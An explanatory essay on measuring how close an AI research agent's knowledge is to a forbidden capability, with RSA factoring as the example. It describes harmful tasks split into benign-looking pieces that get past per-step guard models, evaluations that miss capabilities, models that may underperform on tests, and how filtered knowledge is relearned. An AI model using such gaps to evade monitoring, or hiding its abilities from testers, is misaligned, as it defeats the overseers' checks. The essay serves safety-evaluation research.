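# Measuring how close an AI research agent's knowledge is to a forbidden capability

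## What closeness to a forbidden result means

An AI research agent is a system that plans and carries out research over many steps and keeps what it finds. Today's agents mostly run on large language models. They search the literature, write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next. Making that decision sets them apart from ordinary software. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent when the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

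The operator of an AI research agent may want it to work freely in a field without ever reaching one particular result, the forbidden capability, such as a method for breaking a widely used cipher. If only the result is banned, the agent can come within an afternoon's work of it without breaking a rule. A limit on how close the agent may come would take effect earlier, but it requires a way to measure closeness, and it is not clear that a good one exists. Candidate measures include exams for the agent, trials of how much its knowledge helps other people, counts of the steps still missing, quantities from information theory, and forecasts of the remaining work.

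### Why checking one step at a time is not enough

A filter that checks each action and blocks the harmful ones can miss a harmful task that has been split into pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this with a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into subtasks. Three guard models (classifiers that label requests safe or unsafe) evaluated every subtask without seeing the parent task or the other subtasks, and they labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. The finding concerns attackers who split tasks on purpose, but a research agent splits its work routinely, because research is mostly a long series of small steps that each look acceptable.

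Harmless-looking findings can combine into a new result even when no attacker is involved. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used evidence on blood viscosity to link fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No earlier publication had connected the two. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) takes this to show that a new hypothesis can already be implicit in a literature too large for any one person to read. A filter for papers on Raynaud's syndrome would not have flagged the fish-oil papers.

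One fix is for the monitor to track an agent's history. *SafetyDrift* (2026) records the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can still be undone. The sensitivity and tool levels can only rise. But the sensitivity level is a maximum rather than a total, so an agent that has read four hundred internal documents can have the same level as one that has read a single document, no matter what the four hundred reveal together.

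### The example: an agent that may not learn to factor

Suppose an agent may do number theory but must not obtain a fast method for factoring large numbers. This made-up rule is a convenient example because the mathematics is public and the target is easy to state.

A fast method for factoring large numbers would break RSA, a cipher from 1977 that still protects web certificates, digital signatures and much else. An RSA key begins with two secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and anyone who recovers the primes from it can work out the private key. In the common 2,048-bit version, the primes have about 1,024 bits each and the product has about 617 decimal digits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Crittografia RSA, l’IA avrebbe trovato una crepa*. Multiplying the primes is trivial. The best general method for factoring the product on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve, which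 collects a huge number of arithmetical relations and combines them to find the factors. The usual formula for its running time, without the lower-order terms, gives roughly 10³⁵ operations for a key of this size.

Mathematicians would most like to find, or rule out, a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. *Deterministic methods for finding elements of large multiplicative order* (January 2026) noted that nobody knows of one for ordinary computers, not even an unproven method that seems to work.

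The example has become less fanciful since then. In November 2026 Anthropic released results on the mathematics behind newer ciphers. It found them with unreleased Claude models, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Two days later the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to move to new ciphers faster, citing discoveries AI companies had disclosed to it. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) points out that a joint statement by US agencies the same day named no affected algorithm and did not call RSA broken. Rumours of polynomial-time factoring had circulated the week before and are still unconfirmed.

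### Knowledge stock, forbidden capability, distance

An agent's knowledge stock, *K*, is everything it can draw on at a given time: model weights, working context, stored notes, code and tools. *K* grows as the agent works. Much of it, including what the model absorbed in training, never appears in any list of findings, and outsiders often cannot reconstruct the rest. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

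Write *F* for the forbidden capability, here the fast factoring method. The distance *d*(*K*, *F*) is how much is still missing between the stock and the capability, and closeness is its opposite. When a finding *x* joins the stock, the distance falls by

*d*(*K*, *F*) − *d*(*K* ∪ {*x*}, *F*),

and the largest fall that a single finding can cause is the step size.

So far *d*(*K*, *F*) has no value, because how much is missing depends on who is trying, what they have to work with, and what would count as success.

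Shor's algorithm makes the dependence on resources the easiest to see. Peter Shor published it in 1994. It factors integers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and it appears many times in the training data of any large language model. For an actor who owned a big, reliable quantum computer, the distance to *F* would already be close to zero. Nobody has built such a machine, as Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) notes. Without one, the same knowledge is not enough to break RSA. Ordinary hardware matters too. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) cites a hobbyist's factoring of a 140-digit number, which took about 6,000 core-hours, or a month on an eight-core desktop. Newsroom America also reports that an engineer at Anthropic factored a 270-digit number with an old algorithm, and that Claude's part was to organise the machines.

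Closeness also depends on the actor's skill. Half a page of notes on a better sieve may be enough for a specialist but useless to a good programmer who has never implemented one. The actor could be the agent itself or someone who steals its notes, and the distance is different for each.

How close the agent is also depends on what counts as "fast". Suppose it found a factoring method whose operation count was the tenth power of the number's length in bits. That is polynomial time, so the method would meet a mathematician's criterion and be a major result. But TecnoAndroid calculates that RSA-2048 would take about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, or 41 million years on a machine that does a billion billion operations a second, so the method would be useless to a thief.

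Something similar has happened with a neighbouring family of ciphers. Anthropic's main November result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which underlie the new "post-quantum" standards. The computation it needs grows only a little faster than a polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that, if the result is correct, nobody can keep treating these problems as hard for quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, emphasised that at the key sizes in the standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than existing attacks. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different targets. If the result is correct, it closed the distance to showing that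 these problems are not hard in theory for quantum computers, but it did not visibly shorten the distance to breaking a deployed key with less computation. The group expects improved versions of the attack soon.

A criterion also needs a deadline. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to decrypt once they can. Someone who can wait ten years to read a message is closer to success than someone who must forge a signature this week.

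Public statements about closeness tend to omit the details that an enforceable rule would need. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, estimated that breaking public-key cryptography is no harder, as pure mathematics, than the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic had just announced as solved (Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* relays the remark from The Times). His judgment is about as well informed as one could ask for, but it doesn't specify a key length, a machine or a deadline, so nobody could enforce a rule written in those terms.

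In the factoring example, the actor is a small team of trained programmers, its resources are a rented cluster of ordinary computers, and success means recovering the primes of a newly generated 2,048-bit key within thirty days. With these choices fixed, *d*(*K*, *F*) at least has a definite meaning.

### Budget, margin and proximity penalty

A budget is a cap on the total closeness that an agent may accumulate over many research steps. It requires a measure that adds up, so that the increments for a hundred findings sum to the closeness the hundred provide together. Some quantities add up this way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add over time, so 0.01 a month for a year makes 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. But nobody has measured the productivity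 of safety research in units of hazard, as the same paper concedes, and closeness to a factoring method does not even have an agreed unit.

A margin is the minimum distance from the forbidden result at which research must stop. Setting one requires a bound on the measurement error, because the true distance may be shorter than the measured one, and a bound on the step size, because the next finding may cover the remaining distance.

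A proximity penalty is a term in the agent's objective that grows as the distance to the forbidden result shrinks. Setting it correctly requires knowing how a fall in distance from 40 to 30 compares with a fall from 20 to 10. Otherwise, the penalty for one of them will be wrong.

### Six tests for any measure

These needs, together with the trouble over actors and criteria, suggest what to ask of a proposed measure.

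- Does it count what findings are worth together? Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome were worth little to each other until someone put the papers side by side.
- Does it count computation as well as data? An RSA public key already fixes its two primes. If all that mattered were what the data imply, everyone with a web browser would be at distance zero. What they lack is a calculation they can afford.
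- Does it move before arrival? One could hand the agent a 2,048-bit key every morning and see whether it returns the primes. The result would be "no" every day until the day it was too late.
- Can somebody estimate it without reaching the target? The surest way to learn how much work remains is to do the work, which is exactly what the rule forbids.
- Is its step size bounded? If one lemma can take the agent from far away to finished, a margin gives no protection, however carefully somebody reads the distance beforehand.
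- Does it say for whom it holds? A reading without an actor, resources and a success criterion is a reading of nothing in particular.

### Counting papers

Suppose the agent's owner uses the crudest measure available, the number of papers on factoring that the agent has read, and stops the agent at fifty papers. This count takes almost no effort to compute, and two auditors with the same log would agree on it. It also meets the requirement of estimating closeness without reaching the target, because nobody has to find a factoring method, or come close to finding one, to compute it.

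It also adds up exactly, which seems to suit a budget, but the total can grow with papers that barely help anyone factor a large key. *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) proves a better bound for methods that use no randomness and rest on no unproven assumption. For a number *N* the bound is slightly below the fifth root of *N*, which for a 2,048-bit key is around 10¹²³ operations, far more than the sieve's 10³⁵. *Optimization of Quadratic Sieve Algorithm Implementation for Large Integer Factorization* (Guan, Zhuang and Mastorakis, 2025) tunes the inner loops of an older sieve. Google Research published six AI-written papers in November 2026 that some people took for the source of the RSA rumours. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the technology chief of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger replied that the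 six papers only proved the running time of the known sieve without the usual unproven assumptions, and left the recommended key lengths unchanged. Together these eight papers use up a sixth of the allowance but leave the small team with its rented cluster about where it started.

The count also misses things that matter. *On a cyclic structure of generators modulo primes* (2026) does not look like a factoring paper from its title, but it shows that, under an assumption about where certain primes occur, computing a particular triplet of numbers is equivalent in difficulty to factoring an RSA number. *Deterministic integer factorization from abundance decisions* (2026) extracts factors from answers to an old and seemingly harmless question, whether a number is smaller than the sum of its proper divisors. Suppose the agent found a quick way to answer that question while working on something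 else. Because the count scores each finding separately, it would give the routine zero and the paper one, even though the two together would be the forbidden method.

A reading list also fails as a measure of closeness when the result depends on computation, and the reason is simpler. Factoring the 270-digit number took organised hardware but no new idea, so a reading list would not have shown how close anyone was to doing it. It also would not show any progress an agent made by spending a month thinking instead of reading.

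The count rises from the first paper on, before the agent reaches *F*, but it tracks how much the agent has read rather than how close it is to *F*. An agent could reach a count of fifty by reading tuning papers and still not have *F*, or it could reach *F* at twelve. Each paper adds at most one to the count, whether it contains a faster inner loop or a practical polynomial-time algorithm, so the count doesn't limit how much closer a single paper can bring the agent to *F*. A margin of ten papers can therefore look safer than it is.

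The count does not account for differences between agents. Fifty papers in an agent's notes give the same reading whether the agent has a rented cluster or a laptop. A newly started agent that has opened no papers scores zero, even if it learned most of that literature during training.

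## Testing what the agent knows and how far it gets

The operator of the factoring agent could ask it questions about factoring, give it numbers to factor, and use the results to estimate how close its knowledge is to the forbidden capability. How much of the agent's knowledge these tests cover depends on whether that knowledge is in the model's weights, in its context (the text it is currently processing), or in the agent's notes, code and tools.

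Testing the model without its notes or tools measures only what is in its weights. The model could fail every question even though the agent's notes contain the lemma that makes factoring fast. To cover notes and tools, the operator has to test the whole agent with access to its files, and the result applies only to the files as they were that day. The operator can also read the files directly, which is easier if the agent keeps good records. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system from 2004, logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form so that anyone could audit a claim. But even a complete log doesn't show what the model can do with its contents.

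### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions, released in March 2024, that researchers have widely used to test models for hazardous knowledge. Its biology section has 1,273 questions with four options each. WMDP is called a proxy because its questions, written by experts, cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones.

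A model can earn part of its score on this set with little knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% right, against 25% for guessing. They also found that three large models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the questions. All three were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the set. A model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained scored 53% on the full set and 43% without those questions, so shortcuts may account for about a third of its lead over guessing.

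The set is also now too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 72%.

Better questions would still test recall. A student can name the stages of the number field sieve and still be months away from writing a program that can factor numbers, and an agent with a working sieve in its code folder might be bad at naming the stages. O'Brien and colleagues say that the biology questions cover factual knowledge, and that real capability may also require using tools or interpreting images.

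Whoever writes an exam needs to know the answers, which is a further problem when nobody has the forbidden capability yet. An examiner can ask about the published factoring sieves in any detail but can't ask about the missing idea, so an agent that had worked out half of that idea would get the same mark as an agent that had none of it.

### Why failing a test is weak evidence of ignorance

A model that passes a sound test has the capability, but one that fails may also have it if the testers did not bring out its best performance. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out that performance through better prompts, more attempts, extra training, and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).

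*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much scaffolding can change a score. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class. A project called Naptime then built new scaffolding around the model without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had used the 5% to judge how close the model was to the capability would have been wrong by almost the whole scale.

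Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. Scores for an unchanged model often rise gradually as people find better ways to run it. A test can therefore show that an agent has come at least a certain distance toward the forbidden result, but an operator enforcing a limit on closeness needs to know that the agent has come no further than that limit.

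How serious this is depends on the actor. Against human thieves, the testers only have to draw more ability out of the model than the thieves could. The testers have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training or train the model on the dangerous task itself. In the factoring example, they would have to match a small team of programmers working for thirty days, which is a demanding but limited task. If the actor is the agent itself, the testers have no such benchmark, because the agent may be better than any tester at using its own abilities. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could.

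### Relearning cost

Extra training is a strong form of elicitation, and the amount a model needs can serve as a measure of distance. Suppose a model's developers kept certain texts out of its training, or tried to erase what it had learned from them. The relearning cost is how much training on those texts the model then needs to become as good as one that never lacked them.

Let *L*(*n*) be the model's loss on the subject, meaning how badly it predicts text about it, after *n* tokens of training, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Let *L*\* be the loss of a reference model that trained on everything. The amount of training needed to relearn the subject is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *L*\*. This amount is measured in tokens, whereas an exam mark has no unit. It also helps to separate missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, since a model that still has the knowledge in its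 weights usually recovers it quickly.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public experiment of this kind at the time. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they first removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training set. Accuracy on the harder biology questions, those without the known shortcuts, fell from 43% to 35%. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, which is chance level. Scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

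Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised a filtered model's score by about two points and the unfiltered model's by about the same, so the filtered model was not simply less used to the format.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The researchers are cautious about this result because the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand. They suspect that collecting good texts would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, in which case the token count leaves out most of the expense.

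A newer study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), makes it harder to say what the token count measures. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared filtering alone with filtering plus RMU and filtering plus suppression. RMU is an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. In suppression, every fiftieth training step is followed by a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The study also tested a finer filter that blanks out single medical tokens instead of whole documents. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column shows the rise in error on medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model, before any retraining.

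| Treatment | Rise in error on medical questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model treated with RMU scored lowest of the four on the questions, but it caught up after 0.15 million tokens. The suppressed model scored slightly higher, yet it needed almost fourteen times as many. So a test can measure models' current performance correctly and still rank them wrongly by how close they are to the capability.

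The developers removed the same fifth of the corpus from the training data of both the suppressed model and the model with plain document filtering, but the amount of training needed to relearn the material still differed by a factor of twenty. Much of that difference must come from how the weights are arranged and how easily further training can change them. The amount of retraining needed therefore measures how far the model is from the capability for someone who intends to retrain it, not how many facts the model is missing.

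The amount of text a filtered model needs to catch up also depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict held-out medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with plain filtering needed 100,000, roughly the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on answering questions and found resistance to relearning after three thousand times as much text. The models and subjects also differ, but in its first hundred thousand tokens a model is presumably learning some of the style of medical papers as well as medicine.

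The same gap in knowledge can look large or small depending on the unit used to measure it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to be as bad at medicine as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained with single medical tokens removed. The gap grew with model size. Yet when Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of filter to a somewhat smaller model, training on 0.23 million tokens was enough to undo it by their criterion. That is about 0.001% of the tokens used in the model's original training. The seven-thousandfold figure is the right scale for comparing two training runs, but someone who already has the finished model and a collection of medical papers needs very little further training to give it the missing capability.

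Further training on enough of the right data can eliminate the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. It scored them by rank correlation, which measures how closely the order a model predicts matches the order measured in the laboratory. Before further training, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one on viral proteins. Training on a mixture of viral and other data closed part of the gap. A version that was first trained on the withheld data ended up with no measurable gap.

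All these experiments require the withheld texts. In the factoring example there are none, because nobody has written down a fast method, so there is nothing to train on and no reference model to compare against. Where the texts exist, running the measurement to the end produces a model with the forbidden knowledge. An operator could use the amount of training needed for relearning to check that a model had really lost an existing capability, but not to measure how close an agent was to developing a new one.

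### When the missing facts are in the context

A research agent doesn't need to have a fact in its weights if it can look the fact up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the summary containing the answer. The filtered models, trained with 8% of the documents removed, did well on the open-book version, about as well as the unfiltered model.

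Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did help here. It retrains the model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material, and models trained this way often failed even when given the answer. No defence in the study withstood further retraining combined with open-book access.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. This argument concerns uplift to people, which trials with human participants can measure, and it is less reassuring about an agent that reads for itself. An agent with a filtered model and a good library may be a short distance from the result even if the model would need a lot of training to relearn the filtered material, because the distance *d*(*K*, *F*) covers everything the agent can draw on, including sources outside its weights.

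An open-book exam is closer to what the operator needs if the agent consults its own notes. But the study supplied the right summary with each question, so it didn't test whether an agent with ten thousand notes can find the two that belong together, as Swanson did with his fish-oil papers.

### Graded tasks

Giving the agent real tasks tests its weights, context and tools together, and if the tasks have steps or levels, the result can be more than pass or fail. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three biological tasks, each corresponding to one stage on a possible route to misuse. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together, get a sequence past DNA suppliers' safety screening, and write a program for a laboratory robot. The agents could run code and, for the second and third tasks, search the web.

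For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and gave them up to five hours per task, without AI. The experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model that produced a score beat the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs.

The experts' low averages make this result less decisive. Some of their errors were in programming rather than biology, and they had only five hours. Outperforming a biologist who has an afternoon doesn't show that an agent could match what a small team could do in a month.

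The screening task is the most relevant to a forbidden discovery because it was the only one with no published solution to follow. The models were weakest on this task. It also has the most missing results, because Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. A refusal is good for safety, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Refusals also affect some of the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score for designing fragments, but it had refused more than half of the samples on that task.

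Liu and colleagues also tried the robot programs in a real laboratory, using the older model o4-mini-high. All three attempts succeeded, a better rate than the same model had achieved in simulation. They think the difference arose because an assistant in the laboratory kept passing error messages back to the model until the program ran, while in simulation the model often didn't check its work. The less realistic test had therefore made the model seem further from the capability than it was.

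Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't test other stages of the route. Full marks on two stages don't bring an actor near the end if a third, untested stage takes years.

### Reading a level off a curve

With enough tasks of increasing difficulty, testers can plot success rate against difficulty and summarise the curve in one number. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a post by the AI security company Irregular, describes fixing a success rate in advance, for example 10%, and reporting the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

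An agent's measured capability level depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Suppose an agent solves 95% of tasks at level 2, 60% at level 3, 20% at level 4 and 5% at level 5. With linear interpolation between these points, its capability level is about 4.7 at a 10% threshold and about 3.3 at a 50% threshold. If the forbidden capability is at level 5, the agent is just short of it at the 10% threshold but nearly two levels away at the 50% threshold.

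The low threshold is usually better for a forbidden result because the agent can try again. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Factoring is an extreme case because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying two numbers, and failed attempts use only computing time.

Irregular adds that several combinations of capabilities can often lead to the same threat, and that a system poses the risk once it has any one complete combination. The distance that matters is therefore the distance to the nearest complete combination. An average over all the tests would hide how close a system is to that combination if it is far from most of the others.

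A series of increasingly hard tasks also needs tasks at the right levels of difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that testers see progress before the threshold. In the factoring example, the natural series would be numbers with more and more digits. Without a complete fast method, how far an agent gets depends on its computing power and engineering. An agent that has most of a fast method but lacks one lemma may therefore get exactly as far as an agent that knows only the published sieves, and the tasks would show no difference between them until the first agent had the lemma.

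### What halfway meant on a 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests agents on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Before April it would have been natural to say that the best result was halfway. That is right as a count of steps, but an average of 16 is compatible with very different distances. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

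*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*).

This equals 16 when *p* is about 95.3%. Such an agent would complete the entire attack about 22% of the time, since 0.953³² ≈ 0.22. To complete it in 30% of attempts, the agent would need a *p* of about 96.3%, one percentage point more. An agent that scored "halfway" would then already be able to do every step and would only need to be a little more reliable.

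Suppose instead that the first 16 steps are easy for the agent and it cannot do the seventeenth. The average is again 16, but the agent never finishes, however often it tries. It lacks only one skill, which the next model might have or which might take years to develop. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so neither picture is exactly right. To tell which is closer, we need to know where each attempt ended, and the average doesn't show that.

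The second half of the route took little time to cover. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, about two months before the institute's report on Mythos Preview, and nobody could have predicted that interval from the number 16. The later result is also imprecise, since 3 successes in 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. This imprecision hardly matters for a forbidden capability, because the first complete run already crosses the threshold.

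### Time horizons and the choice of scoring

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which METR either knows or estimates. It fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The method is close to Irregular's with the threshold at 50%, but hours are easier to interpret than invented levels. They also seem to measure the agent's distance from a capability. For example, if the remaining work would take a person 40 hours and the agent's horizon is 60 hours, the capability is probably within the agent's reach.

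In June 2026 METR published three values for the time horizon of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The differences came from the scoring. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, so the two higher values deserve little weight.

An operator enforcing a rule could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used. If the forbidden result is 40 hours of work away, an 11-hour horizon suggests that the agent would usually fail, and a 71-hour horizon suggests that it would usually succeed. Even a reliable figure would be an average over METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The last 40 hours on a factoring method might consist of routine programming or of coming up with an idea, and an hour of programming is not equivalent to an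 hour spent looking for an idea.

### Two readings of how close AI is to directing its own research

Some developers watch for self-directed AI research in their own models, and Anthropic has measured it in two ways. Its R&D Automation Index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also checked whether AI had at least doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period, and found no such acceleration.

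The two findings can both be true. Suppose research were a fixed sequence of work, the 26% were a share of the time it takes, and Claude did its part instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Under the same generous assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the speed. Actual research isn't a fixed sequence, and Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done, which would make the speedup smaller still.

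The two measures of closeness have opposite weaknesses. The index moves early and by a lot, but its scale is hard to interpret because the last tenth of the work may be harder to hand over than the first nine tenths. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Today's models are far stronger, but nobody outside the company can check the 26% figure.

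The acceleration test is closer to what people worry about, and its criterion is clear. But it gives the same "no" for a 1.1-fold acceleration as for a 1.9-fold one, and a doubling has to last for some time before anyone can confirm that it is "sustained". A company that waited for this signal would learn of the change months after it began.

### How far a ladder of tests lags behind

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the delay between a system gaining a capability and testers detecting it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all capabilities on one scale of danger. A system's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ. The testers have tests at many levels, and their estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which the system passes one. The system always fails tests above its true level. It may also fail tests below that level, because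 the tests are imperfect or because nobody elicited the capability. A function *r*(*u*) describes how good the tests at level *u* are.

The estimate can only be *y* or lower if every test between *y* and the true level missed. The probability of that is

P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

If the tests are equally good everywhere, so that *r* is a constant *k*, this becomes exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*)). When the true level is well above zero, the estimate is too low by 1/*k* on average. Better tests shrink the error, but with any finite *k* the system is on average more dangerous than it looks. For the factoring agent, the measured distance to *F* would be systematically too long.

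Bova and colleagues work through an example with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and a system that gains one unit per period. With good tests, the average lag between crossing the threshold and detecting it is 0.5 periods. With tests a quarter as good, the average lag is 1.5 periods, and there is a chance of just under 10% that the crossing goes unnoticed until the system reaches level 10. From these results, *k* appears to be about 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With *k* at 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing until level 10 would be exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

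The lag gets much worse when the ladder has fewer tests near the top, which tends to happen because hard tests are expensive to build. When Bova and colleagues lower the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% with the good tests and about 40% with the weaker ones. Yet the average lag with the weaker tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods, because it includes only detected crossings, and most crossings are detected early or not at all. An operator who looked only at how quickly past crossings were detected would think the tests had improved.

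If the danger threshold itself is up where the tests are thin, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%.

If all the tests are above the threshold, the estimate stays far too low while the system approaches, and the first sign of trouble may come after it has already crossed. Testing only near the system's present level also fails if progress speeds up, because the tests fall further behind each time. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between the current level and the more dangerous ones. Some developers also stop at a safety buffer below the threshold to make up for the lag.

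The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published test results from two organisations and concluded that *r* is hard to infer from real tests, so nobody knows whether an actual ladder has a *k* of 2 or 0.2. The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms and that one scale is enough for all dangers. The second assumption is doubtful when several routes lead to the target.

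For a research agent, the assumption of steady progress matters most. A lag of 1.5 periods is tolerable if the agent gains one unit per period and the operator has planned for the lag. But an agent that goes from level 4 to level 10 with a single finding passes every level in between before the next round of testing. Even the weaker tests would detect the crossing about 92% of the time in that round, but the forbidden capability would already be in the agent's notes.

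## Measuring how much the knowledge helps someone who tries

In the factoring example, the worry is that a small team of trained programmers could get hold of the agent's notes. Tests of the agent alone don't show how much those notes would help them. The direct way to find out is to give the notes to one group of similar programmers and compare their results with those of another group working without the notes. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much access to a model or a body of knowledge increases an actor's success at a task.

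### How an uplift trial works

The researchers choose an actor, for example programmers with five years' experience and no training in number theory. They set a task and fix the conditions, such as how long people have and which machines they can use. Then they randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the help, or a control group, which works under the same conditions without it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that most of the good programmers end up in the same group.

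The control group usually has internet access, because a real thief would have it too. The study therefore measures how much the knowledge helps beyond what a search engine provides. The measured gain would probably be larger if the control group had only a textbook.

Before anyone sees the data, the researchers choose the endpoint, which is the outcome that counts as success. If they chose it afterwards, they could nearly always find some outcome on which the treatment group did better. Finally, they compare the two groups' success rates. The result can look large or small depending on how they express it.

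### The same gain as a difference, a ratio and an odds ratio

Let *p*₀ be the control group's success rate and *p*₁ the treatment group's. The risk difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the risk ratio is *p*₁/*p*₀. (The word "risk" comes from medicine and here means the probability of success.) The odds of success are the probability of succeeding divided by the probability of failing, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups:

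[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

If help raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the risk difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.25.

For a study in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The institute scores such protocols on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used frontier models as for people who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute doesn't give the two groups' success rates alongside this figure, and very different pairs of rates can produce the same odds ratio.

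| Success without help | Success with help | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 |
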